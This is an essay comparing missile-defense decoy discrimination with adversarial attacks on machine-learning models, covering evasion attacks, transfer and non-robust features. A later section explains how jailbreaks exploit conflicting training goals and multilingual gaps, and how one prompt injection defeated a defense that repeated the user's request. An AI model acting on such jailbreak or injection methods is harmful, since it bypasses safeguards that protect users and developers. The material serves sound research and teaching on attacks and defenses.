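Each defended silo faces 8 warheads and 40 decoys. At *K* = 2, the sensor flags about 7 of the warheads and 8 of the decoys, so it is right about four decoys out of five, but the defense still uses more than half its kill vehicles on decoys. If *K* falls to 1.5, the number of kill vehicles needed rises by almost half. Kintner found that this number depended more on *K* than on any other quantity in the model, and he thought *K* was also the hardest to predict. He did not trust the exact figures, because nobody could specify any of the inputs until the Soviet threat was better known and a real system had been designed.

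The panel objected to *K* itself. By 1989 it was a standard measure among SDI's designers, who calculated the value they needed and set it as a goal for the sensors. A bell curve describes random variation reasonably well, but the panel pointed out that the attacker may control most of the variation. Soviet designers could build several kinds of decoy, so that the index values formed several humps, one of them at the same values as the warheads. The average separation for the whole mixture could then seem adequate even though the defense mistook one kind of decoy for a warhead nearly every time. The panel wanted detailed simulations of the objects to check calculations from *K*. It said that even the best data would give the defense only "degrees of maybe" about each object.

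### Ten warheads and fifteen interceptors

The panel gave rough goals for the first SDI system. Its sensors should identify more than 75 percent of the warheads in midcourse, and the number of false targets (other objects mistaken for warheads) should stay below 25 percent of the number of true targets.

Suppose that 10 warheads arrive with 100 decoys, and that the defense has 15 interceptors, each of which destroys whatever it is fired at. If the sensors just meet the panel's targets, they flag an average of 7.5 warheads and 2.5 decoys. The defense can engage all ten flagged objects and have five interceptors left, but an average of 2.5 warheads get through because the sensors misclassified them as decoys.

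Now suppose that the attacker brings better decoys, and the sensors mistake half of them for warheads. They still flag 7.5 warheads, but they also flag 50 decoys, for a total of 57.5 objects. The defense can fire at only 15 of these. If it picks them at random, the expected number of warheads among them is

15 × 7.5 / 57.5 ≈ 2.

About eight warheads get through. Firing at 15 of the 110 objects at random would have stopped 1.4 warheads on average, so the sensors are now nearly useless. They still identify 75 percent of the warheads, as before, but that figure is meaningless without the false-alarm rate.

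In Kintner's model, the better decoys have reduced *K* from about 2.6 to about 0.7. The defense could respond with a stricter threshold. If it ranks all the objects and fires only at the 15 that look most like warheads, it will hit about three warheads instead of two, which is the most it can achieve with these measurements by moving the threshold.

An attacker can also make the defense miss the panel's targets by using more decoys per warhead, without improving the decoys. To meet the target, the sensors can mistake decoys for warheads at most a quarter as many times as there are real warheads. With 100 decoys and 10 warheads, that is 2.5 percent of the decoys. The panel thought an all-out attack might involve about 10,000 warheads and a million penetration aids. The sensors could then mistake no more than 2,500 penetration aids for warheads, or one in 400. A sensor with the 2.5 percent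 error rate allowed in the smaller attack would mistake 25,000.

### The defense's replies

All these calculations assume the attacker can build good decoys in large numbers, and the panel doubted this was easy. Its members had seen American engineers struggle to develop penetration aids for their own missiles. They thought the Soviet Union would probably not have decoys indistinguishable from warheads in time for the first SDI system.

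A sensor could sometimes tell decoys from warheads by their motion. The bus's thrusters disturb a light object more than a heavy one, so decoys tend to leave with a wider range of wobbles than warheads do, and a good radar can detect the difference. The panel thought this might be one of the most useful clues. Soviet designers could respond by steadying the decoys or by making the warheads wobble randomly. The panel also noted that Americans would learn the details reliably only by watching Soviet decoys in flight.

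An object's path also helps the defense decide whether to intercept it if the targets are small. The panel expected radar to predict an impact point to within perhaps 100 meters. A defense of missile silos could then ignore any object that would miss every silo by several hundred meters, so the attacker would have to aim the decoys as well as the warheads. Predicting impact points helps much less in defending cities. Kintner notes that a large warhead can devastate an undefended target from up to ten miles away, so a decoy released beside a warhead would almost always look threatening.

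The panel's main advice was to measure everything at once. An attacker who can fool an infrared sensor still has to make the same lightweight decoy fool a radar and a visible-light camera while it moves like a warhead. In Kintner's count, each new type of sensor adds equations, and changing a decoy's properties to fool one sensor may make it less convincing to another. Combining sensors is probably the best answer to his argument, because he considered only a passive infrared system. The panel admitted that nobody could fully quantify the advantage, but said that engineering experience strongly supported the approach.

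The defense could also disturb the objects and see how they respond. A cloud of dust in their path, for example, would slow light objects more than heavy ones. The panel considered dust feasible in principle and said planners had neglected it mainly because of its cost. It recommended a small research program in case everything else failed. Kintner considered probing the objects at close range with radar or lasers from interceptors, but he could not see what difference between warheads and decoys this would reveal.

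The atmosphere is the most dependable means of separating warheads from light decoys, but it works very late. According to the American Physical Society group, the air strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes, so each interceptor base can protect only a limited area. That may be enough for a silo, since Kintner estimates that the defense can let a warhead come within about a mile of one. Successes against shorter-range missiles are poor evidence about midcourse defense, because Israel's Iron Dome and the American Patriot system intercept their targets inside the atmosphere, where light decoys do not work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* likewise says that Iron Dome's record is not evidence for a defense of the United States.

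A defense with enough kill vehicles could fire at everything and avoid having to sort warheads from decoys. Kintner describes an early American kill vehicle designed to weigh only 15 pounds, less than one of the decoys he describes. At that weight, the defense might have fired at both decoys and warheads. But a version the Air Force was developing for use against satellites became much heavier and far more expensive, and Lockheed's newer kill vehicle weighed several hundred pounds.

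The panel was wary of confident claims about both discrimination and decoys. Briefers had shown it two supposed solutions to midcourse discrimination, and both "would require the cooperation of the offense". One worked only if Soviet designers let their warheads and decoys wobble in noticeably different ways. The panel wanted equal skepticism toward people who invented supposedly unbeatable decoys.

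### The problem in 2025 and 2026

The kill vehicles of the present American system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, face the same difficulty that Kintner described for infrared telescopes. The American Physical Society group reports that a warhead and the objects around it appear to the kill vehicle's infrared sensor as points about one minute before impact, and that the sensor can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds. Ground radars also examine the objects, but the current kill vehicles have little ability to receive and use radar data after they separate from their boosters.

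The system has 44 interceptors. Because they are not very reliable, operators would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead. At that rate, the stock would cover about nine to eleven objects, so one missile with a single warhead and ten convincing decoys could exhaust it. The Pentagon plans to add 21 interceptors that carry several kill vehicles each. These would let the defense engage more objects but would not help it identify the warhead.

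Flight tests have revealed little about discrimination. By the American Physical Society group's count, the system destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Some tests included decoys, but the testers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use that difference. In Kintner's terms, they made *K* very large and told the computer which curve was which. These tests show that a kill vehicle can sometimes hit an object that engineers have already identified for it. They don't show whether it would succeed or fail against good decoys, because as of 2021 no flight test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.

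The study group expects the sorting problem to persist even if engineers fix the interceptors' other faults, and it gives the current system little chance against anything beyond the simplest attacks over the next 15 years. The group is judging the systems the Pentagon has built or planned, and does not claim that better sorting is physically impossible. A 2012 National Academies study had recommended a redesigned system in which several powerful radars and infrared sensors would watch the objects together for long periods, much as the 1989 panel had advised. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements instead. One project would have used lasers on drones to track the objects and tell them apart, but the 2022 budget request included no money for it.

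Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, disagreed with the first version of the study. Supporters of missile defense have since become more ambitious. In May 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the government had chosen a design for a much larger system, the Golden Dome. Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* gives its cost as $175 billion and says Trump expected it to be operating before the end of his term. The following month, the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) said the question was no longer whether the United States could build a comprehensive defense, but whether it would choose to. The flight tests that the American Physical Society group reviewed do not justify that confidence, at least for telling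 warheads from decoys in midcourse.

The critics also don't have much new evidence. *The "Golden Dome"*, an abstract for a physics meeting in April 2026, says that the existing system has yet to demonstrate a reliable defense against a realistic threat, but it draws on the American Physical Society report. The assessment by the Union of Concerned Scientists draws on the same report, and the organization's Laura Grego co-chaired the study group. These three publications are better read as one body of evidence. The details of North Korea's decoys are also secret, so the study group had to reason from physics and from what North Korea has shown in missile tests.

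The group left Russia and China out of its analysis and expected their missiles to be much harder to stop. American intelligence agencies had judged in 1999 that both countries had been working for decades on ways to defeat missile defenses.

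## How chosen inputs defeat a trained model

A decoy designer needs an object that is light enough to carry and looks like a warhead to the sensor. Similarly, someone attacking a trained model can make only limited changes and tries to push a score in the wrong direction. Machine learning researchers can state this problem in one line and run the attack as often as they like, so they know much more about how it works than anyone knew about Soviet decoys.

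### The attack as a search

A training procedure needs a number for how wrong each of the model's answers is. Researchers call this number the loss. It is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, state the usual form of the attacker's problem:

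*δ*\* = arg max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ < *ε*.

As before, *x* is an ordinary input, *y* is its correct label and *δ* is the attacker's change. *L* is the loss, and "arg max" means the change that makes the loss largest within the size limit *ε*. More generally, the attacker picks *δ* from a set of allowed changes that depends on the attacker's situation. For a malicious file, the set might contain every edit that leaves the file able to do its damage.

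Finding the change to an input that maximizes a model's loss is computationally intractable in general, so attackers look for a change that raises the loss enough to cause an error. If they find none, a poor search may have missed one.

The first attack of this kind appeared in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which was presented at a conference in 2013. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits them with first demonstrating that an optimization procedure could evade learned models, before anyone had reported the problem in deep networks. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files. Such a detector gives each file a score *g*(*x*), which is positive if the file looks malicious and negative if it looks legitimate. The attacker starts with a malicious file, works out which small change would lower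 the score fastest, makes that change, and repeats the process until the file has changed as much as a set limit allows. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it is also used in training. The attacker pushes the score as low as possible because the defender could catch a file that scored just below zero by moving the threshold slightly.

Biggio and colleagues noticed that the search could wander off into regions that contained almost no training examples. An attacker who had only an estimate of the detector's score could not rely on it there. They therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to known legitimate files:

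minimize *ĝ*(*x*) − *λ* × (estimated density of legitimate files near *x*),

where *ĝ* is the attacker's estimate of the score and *λ* sets how much the resemblance counts. They called the second term "mimicry."

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep neural networks, which are built from many layers of simple calculations. For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely altered version of the image that the network misclassified. They altered a varied set of photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labeled all of them "ostrich."

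In tests on handwritten digits, small changes chosen to mislead a network caused more errors than much larger random ones. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

### Ten thousand small changes

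Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the inputs that fool a model lie in tiny regions that ordinary tests would almost never hit, even though there is one close to every test image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation that needs only multiplication and addition.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label based on whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a small gray image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose also that an attacker can change each input by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1.

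An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all of them push the same way, so the score moves by

10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0.

Now suppose that a tester decides by coin flip whether to raise or lower each input. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement is only

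√10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

Both changes are the same size at every pixel, but one has a hundred times the effect of the other. With *n* inputs, the ratio is √*n*, so it grows with the size of the image. For a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it is almost 400.

If the image's score is 0.5 above the boundary, the attacker can move it across with half the permitted change. A tester who tried a million random changes would almost certainly not see one that moved the score by more than 0.06, and might reasonably conclude that changes this small are harmless. The tester would be right about random changes but would have learned nothing about changes chosen by an attacker. Running the test for longer would not help, because the chance that any one random change would move the score by 0.5 is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰.

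The attacker does not need to know all the weights. Someone who guesses the right direction for 7,500 of the inputs and the wrong one for 2,500 still gains a net 5,000 contributions, just enough to move the score by 0.5. This helps explain transfer, in which an attack found on one model also works on another. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights partly lines up with another's. The researchers attacked a deep network and gave the same images to a simple linear classifier. When both models got an image wrong, their labels matched 85 percent of the time.

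The other experiments in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" fit the arithmetic well, in which many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate got 99 percent wrong after an attack that left the digits readable. A deep network trained on images with random noise still misclassified 86 percent of the attack images, compared with 89 percent for a network without this training. Training on attack images reduced the figure to 18 percent.

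Deep networks are not linear, however. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by tracing a network's output along the path from an ordinary image to its attacked version. The output did not change linearly, and its slope changed more often in the attack direction than in random directions. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports further evidence on both sides.

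The linear explanation has probably failed as a complete account of deep networks. But many small changes to an input can still add up when the function is not perfectly linear, as long as most of them keep pushing the output in the same direction.

### Continuous functions and hidden surprises

Parnas argued that some engineering products are reliable because continuous functions describe their behavior. Such a product "can contain no hidden surprises," he wrote, because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. Engineers can use mathematics to confirm that it will work correctly, provided they keep every part within its normal operating range. Software is unreliable, in his account, because it moves between a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can make it follow a completely different path.

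A neural network runs as software, but most of what it computes is continuous. Its layers multiply and add, then typically replace negative numbers with zero, which bends the function without making it jump. Only the last step, choosing a label from the scores, is discontinuous. By Parnas's standard, a small change in the input should therefore cause only a correspondingly small change in the scores.

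But continuity guarantees very little. It means that the change in the output shrinks to nothing as the change in the input does, and it sets no limit on how steep the function is in between. To limit the steepness, an engineer needs a number *C* such that

‖*φ*(*x* + *r*) − *φ*(*x*)‖ ≤ *C*‖*r*‖ for every input *x* and every change *r*,

where *φ* is the function that the network computes and the bars measure total length. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on *C* for AlexNet's eight main layers. None was above 11. But each layer passes its output to the next, so the limits multiply:

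2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 790,000.

No single layer's limit on how much it can amplify a change looks alarming, but together the limits allow a change to grow almost 800,000-fold. The real network may amplify changes far less than that. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would rule them out.

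A function can be vulnerable without being steep. In the linear example, the total length of the attacker's change is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.0, and the score also moves by 1.0, so *C* is only 1. The change is small only in that no single pixel changes much, which is roughly what matters to a viewer. The total length is always close to the largest single change for a device with three or four inputs, but it can be 100 times as large with 10,000 inputs.

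Parnas's claim is wrong as a general statement about continuous functions. He was writing about the traditional branches of engineering, however, and his advice to engineers in those fields still looks sound. They choose the parts themselves and work out how the whole will behave across its operating range, which nobody does for a network with 150,000 inputs.

Continuity even helps the attacker, because the slope of a smoothly varying score shows which way to change the input. The method of Biggio and colleagues works on any classifier whose score has such a slope. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that models that are easy to optimize are also easy to perturb, since training and attack follow the same slopes.

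A hand-written program that branches on yes-or-no conditions gives an attacker less gradient information to use, but Gilmer and colleagues note that chosen inputs can fool hand-written classifiers and people too. SDI's sorting software might also have had gradients, since an index that combines brightness readings into one number can vary smoothly, though Soviet designers could not have measured them.

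### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Training rewards a model for using anything in the data that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

For two classes labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they define a feature as a function *f* that turns an input into a number. Leaving out some technical conditions, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

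average of *y* × *f*(*x*) ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

average of the minimum over *δ* of *y* × *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0.

Features that pass the first test but fail the second are "non-robust." They work well until somebody tampers with them. For example, an object's brightness in one infrared band might separate warheads from discarded fuel tanks very well until the attacker paints them.

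Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They altered ordinary photographs slightly so that an existing network would give them different labels, then used those labels for training. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labeled "cat." They trained a new network from scratch on thousands of these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

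| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new label set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score about 10 percent. The last row is the most surprising. Under the fixed rule, every dog might be labeled "cat," so a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs cats and get every ordinary dog wrong. The new network was right 44 percent of the time, so it must have learned a lot from the faint alterations. They were real evidence for the new label, and the same kind of evidence appears in untouched photographs. This would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data probably learn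 similar patterns.

Researchers disagree about how strange these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are tied to patterns people recognize. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the eyesight to notice them, and asks whether people would use them if they could see them.

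Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that non-robust features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. They cite the researcher Preetum Nakkiran, who had built attack images that taught a new network nothing useful. Critics also questioned a companion experiment, in which the team used an attack-resistant network to make images with most of the non-robust features removed. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack.

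In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this experiment and found that the network trained on the cleaned images resisted attacks much less than one trained directly against them. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, it classified 2.0 percent of images correctly, compared with 61.6 percent for the directly trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken this gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues blame the cleaning instead. They found that the network trained on the cleaned images had gone back to using non-robust features, because the features a network uses depend on how it processes the images as well as on the images themselves.

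They also estimated how often attacks exploit features. They attacked one network, then gave the altered images to four others trained the same way from different random starting points. If the four networks' answers also shifted, the attack had probably changed a feature that they all used, but if the answers hardly moved, it had found a quirk of the first network, which the researchers call an "adversarial bug." Their measure is about 0 when the four networks respond as they did to the original image, and about 1 when their responses change as much as they differ between ordinary images of the two classes.

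| Largest change per pixel | Share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

So the faintest attacks mostly exploit quirks, and stronger ones almost always exploit shared features. Attacks that exploit quirks are also easier to undo. When the researchers built attack images not to transfer, a random crop, flip, rotation or color change restored the correct label about 86 percent of the time. Ordinary attack images kept the wrong label 95 percent of the time after the same changes. These results come from one family of networks on two collections of small images, and Crawford and colleagues expect most attacks to exploit both quirks and shared features. If the results hold more widely, running several similar networks as backups would help against quirks but do little against shared features, which can make all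 the networks fail together.

A good decoy works in almost the opposite way to an attacked photograph. The decoy exploits a sensor that records too little, since many different surfaces can produce the same three brightness totals. If a decoy matches a warhead on everything the sensor measures, no program can tell them apart. The attacked photograph still contains everything a person needs to label it correctly, but it fools a model that responds to too much. A better model might therefore help the machine learning defender, while the missile defender may need a better sensor.

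### Attackers who can make large changes

In most of these experiments, the attacker can make only small changes to the input. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable and found no compelling example.

Attackers often don't need to keep their changes to an input subtle. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video oddly or add a thick border to get it past an automated copyright check, because the audience will put up with either. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, as long as it still carries the advertisement, and malware authors can rewrite anything that doesn't stop the program from working. An attacker who wants to confuse self-driving cars could knock over a stop sign, though many research papers imagine one who puts subtle marks on it instead.

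To show how much the small-change rule matters, Gilmer and colleagues took the best available defense for handwritten digits, which had withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed the background without limit but left each digit and the area right around it alone. The digits were still easy to read, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle. This typically took about six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the model.

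In the optimization, adding to the set of changes an attacker may make can raise the largest possible loss but cannot lower it. Experiments with tiny changes therefore give a minimum for the loss an attacker could cause with larger changes also allowed. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, the tiny changes in the 2014 paper were meant as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but mostly they had not.

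Some attackers can defeat any model that makes mistakes by submitting ordinary, unaltered inputs until it gets one wrong. Many defenses against small changes to inputs also make the model less accurate on ordinary ones, which makes this attack easier.

The people who studied decoys never had this problem with their rules. A Soviet designer had to deliver a working warhead within a weight limit but could change almost anything else. Nobody assumed that a decoy had to resemble some other object so closely that a bystander wouldn't notice the difference.

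### Jailbreaks and disguised warheads

A jailbreak can be written as the same optimization problem with a different set of allowed inputs. The attacker starts with a request the model should refuse and can reword it in any way that keeps its meaning. The loss is high when the model answers. Nasr and colleagues therefore treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the problem researchers had studied in images for a decade.

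An attacker can make a pixel 1 percent brighter, but there is nothing halfway between two words, and a small change in wording can shift a language model's behavior greatly and unpredictably. The gradients that guide attacks on images are therefore much less reliable for text, and people still find many jailbreaks by hand.

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, gives the usual explanation of why jailbreaks exist. It proposes two causes, the first of which is that training gives a model several goals that can conflict. Developers train the model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker looks for a request where refusing would conflict strongly with one of the other goals.

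The bookshop has trained its chatbot not to reveal the endings of detective novels, but also to be thorough and to correct customers' mistakes. When a customer confidently names the wrong murderer, these aims conflict, and the training to correct mistakes will sometimes outweigh the training to keep the ending secret.

The second cause is that refusal training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of the model's training, which includes dozens of languages and styles. If the bookshop's examples of questions to refuse are all in plain English, the chatbot may refuse to reveal the secret in English but reveal it in Portuguese. It can interpret both questions equally well, but its refusal training included nothing like the Portuguese one.

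A prompt injection that Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 looks like a case of conflicting goals. The defense repeated the user's request after any untrusted material so that the model would not lose track of it. The attackers worded their instruction as something the model had to do first in order to carry out that request, so repeating the request did not help. The example is consistent with Wei and colleagues' explanation, but it does not show what happens inside the model.

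Of the Soviet Union's options, anti-simulation is the most like a jailbreak. The attacker disguises something forbidden as something the defense lets through, as when a warhead travels inside a balloon among empty balloons. Biggio and colleagues do this explicitly with a mimicry term, which pulls malicious files toward the region where legitimate ones are common.

But a balloon only has to hide the warhead, which will explode whether or not anyone recognizes it. A disguised request must also get a useful answer from the model it is meant to fool. If the disguise is too good, the model will misunderstand the request and the attacker will get nothing useful. A jailbreak therefore has to keep the request clear enough for the model to answer but unfamiliar enough that it doesn't refuse. The second cause in *Jailbroken* is this gap between what a model can understand and what it has learned to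 refuse.

Ordinary decoys have no obvious counterpart in jailbreaking. A missile attacker gains from making harmless objects look dangerous because the defense has a limited number of interceptors. A language model can refuse any number of requests, so a user gains nothing by making innocent questions look forbidden, unless the developer has people review every flagged request.

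## Testing a defense against attacks nobody has seen

Anyone testing a defense has to find attacks to test it with before the real attacker appears. The 1989 Army Science Board panel described this difficulty most plainly.

### The surrogate threat

As far as the panel knew, the Soviet Union had no working penetration aids and had flown very few tests that might lead to any. But American developers agreed that Soviet engineers could build some, and that this was one of the main Soviet options for responding to SDI. The panel called the situation a paradox. The decision to build the defense might depend on whether its developers could convince themselves that it would work against Soviet devices "that we have never seen."

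Waiting for the real decoys to appear would not solve the problem. The defense would take about ten years to build, and the decoys might take less time. Soviet designers could keep their approach hidden until the Americans had settled the main features of the system and committed to it.

The developers therefore had to invent the Soviet decoys, build them, and test the defense against them. The panel called these invented decoys a "surrogate threat." The decision to go ahead would depend partly on the judgment that the surrogate covered the responses the Soviet Union might plausibly make, and that the design could adapt to whatever the Soviets actually did.

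The panel added that this work would no doubt give the Soviets "helpful guidance." It didn't explain how, but if the Americans flew a mock warhead in a new kind of heat shield and then redesigned their sensors, for example, a Soviet observer could conclude that the shield was worth building. Secrecy would reduce this risk, but the panel also warned that highly classified projects get less outside review and can hide bad physics.

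Defenders often use their own weapons to guess at an opponent's. But American experience with penetration aids consisted only of radar-reflecting wire and some early work on aerosols, balloons and replica decoys. SDI's planners had long hoped that the builders of American offensive missiles would develop decoys for their own use and lend them for tests. The Air Force office responsible told the panel that it had no money for this, so the job fell to the SDI program.

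The panel saw a conflict of interest, because people responsible for a defense have little reason to look for the decoy that defeats it. It recommended that a well-funded group independent of the system's developers manage the building of test decoys.

One supposed solution that briefers had shown the panel illustrates the danger. It relied on heat leaking slowly through the insulating shroud around a warhead, which would eventually reveal the warhead. The calculation assumed a particular shroud thickness, and the Army showed that a slightly thicker shroud would defeat the method, provided such shrouds worked as well in space as in the laboratory. Even an honest designer who had found a method that worked against a plausible shroud had no particular reason to try a thicker one, but an independent decoy builder would have had a reason to.

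An independent group would still be guessing what the Soviet Union would do, though it would be less likely to guess in the defense's favor. The panel compared the contest to a chess game and concluded that the defense's effectiveness would probably always be "a matter of judgment rather than a demonstrable fact."

### How far more testing helps

A little arithmetic shows where the judgment comes in. Let *p* be the chance that the defense succeeds against an attack of the kind its testers used, and *s* its chance against any other kind. If *u* is the chance that the real attack is of another kind, then

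chance of success = (1 − *u*) × *p* + *u* × *s*.

The tests estimate *p* but not *s*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall chance is therefore between (1 − *u*)*p* and (1 − *u*)*p* + *u*. If the defense succeeds against 80 percent of the attacks in its tests, and there is an even chance that the real attack will be different, its chance of success is between 40 and 90 percent. A thousand more tests of the same kind would make the estimate of *p* more precise, but the range would still be 50 points wide, because its width is always *u*.

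The only way to narrow the range is to reduce *u*, either by testing against a wider variety of decoys or by finding out what the opponent is building. The panel recommended both, asking for regular flights to measure test objects, a scaled-down copy of a Soviet bus to see how decoys behaved on release, and better surveillance of the Soviet Union's inland test range. But surveillance can only reveal devices that someone has started to test, and any estimate of *u* is still an opinion about Soviet intentions.

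The panel asked for something similar when it listed what the government should know before deciding to develop the system. One item was a prediction of performance "against the accepted threat," with a confidence of perhaps more than 80 percent. Another was a description of everything still uncertain or not understood. Only the second item allows for the possibility that the accepted threat is the wrong one.

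### The Eastport group's reply

Three years before the panel's report, computing specialists in the Eastport Study Group had argued in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) that people could gain confidence in a defense without a full-scale test. The group was the SDIO panel that Parnas had left, and its members thanked him by name for his contribution.

They agreed with him that nobody could stage a full-scale test of the defense short of war. The same was true of America's offensive missiles, but the group thought there were two good reasons to trust those. Missiles fail independently, so if one type has hit its target in 16 of 20 test flights, planners can use that rate to estimate how many would hit in a whole attack. The offensive force is also diverse, so if Soviet engineers found a way to stop one kind of weapon, the others would still get through.

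The group thought a defense would lose these advantages if its parts depended too heavily on one another. The contractors working on early designs had mostly assumed that every weapon would have access to a shared file of all the objects in the sky. The group proposed small "battle groups" of satellites, arranged like units in an army, that could each fight largely on their own. Testers could try one battle group at a time and, if each worked, infer that the whole defense would work.

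In preliminary simulations, satellites that picked boost-phase targets using only their own sensors needed about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated force would. The group thought simpler software was worth the extra shots, and it warned the SDIO not to save on weapons by writing cleverer programs.

Simulation would cover much of what flight tests could not. The group wanted several simulators, built by different teams so that each could expose errors in the others. Fast simulators would run huge numbers of imaginary battles, and more detailed ones would feed simulated targets to real satellites and test the software that would control them in war. Testers would inject faults, as NASA did in its simulations, and "red teams" would devise attacks. The group thought simulation could largely, though not completely, replace traditional testing if engineers did it with "unprecedented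 thoroughness and finesse."

Dividing the system into fairly separate parts is a strong answer to the problem of complexity. Many software failures come from combinations of events that no programmer thought of, and a system divided this way has fewer combinations. Testers who watch one battle group handle a heavy load also learn something about the others.

Separating the groups is a much weaker answer to unseen tactics. It makes their breakdowns independent, but all of them would still face the same Soviet decoys. Suppose each of 100 groups stops 80 percent of the warheads in tests with American decoys. If the real decoys cut one group's success to 10 percent, they will probably do the same to all the others, and the separate tests would not have revealed this. The comparison with offensive missiles also fails here, because a city does not change its appearance to make a missile miss.

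The group relied on diversity as well as independence. It expected different companies to build different parts of the system, so that a vulnerability in one would be unlikely to recur in the next. That would help if the vulnerability came from one company's programming, but not if two companies' programs both used the same few infrared measurements and a decoy matched a warhead on all of them.

Agreement among the simulators has the same limit. The group wanted them to use the same models of the objects in the battle, so that similar inputs would give similar results. Comparing the results could then expose a programming error in one simulator, but all of them would share any wrong assumption about how a Soviet balloon would look, and all would give the same wrong answer. Testing the midcourse phase would also depend most on simulation. The group thought assigning priorities to warheads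 in midcourse, to keep any one area from being overwhelmed, was worth the extra coordination, but admitted this would be difficult to test directly.

The group's best idea for dealing with unseen tactics was probably the red teams, because a red team looks for attacks that beat the defense instead of running through a list. But a red team working in a simulator can only find attacks the simulator can represent. The group acknowledged that enemy countermeasures were hard to predict and that new sensors often surprised their users. It wanted a system that engineers could modify quickly as countermeasures appeared, which would help between Soviet tests but not during the first battle.

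### A sensor test in 1997

In June 1997 the United States flew a test much like the ones the Army panel had described. A rocket carried an infrared sensor built by Boeing into space to observe, but not try to hit, a mock warhead and eight decoys, all made by Americans.

TRW, a subcontractor, had written the software to pick out the warhead. After the flight, the software extracted features from each object's signal, compared them with the features engineers expected from each type of object, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the mock warhead. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first. The expected features came from simulations of the objects that TRW knew would be on the flight.

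Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, alleged that the company had misrepresented what the software could do. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later accused the contractors and the program office of tampering with the data. Members of Congress asked their auditing office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) describes a test in which engineers learned a good deal about the sensor but did not verify the claim about sorting.

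TRW based its claim on about a third of the signals that the sensor collected. Most of the signals it left out came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was unstable, but some came from the last few seconds. When TRW later analyzed a little more of those last seconds, one decoy began to rise in the ranking, although the mock warhead stayed first. The investigators could not determine whether the remaining seconds contained usable data, or whether another object would have ranked first if TRW had included them.

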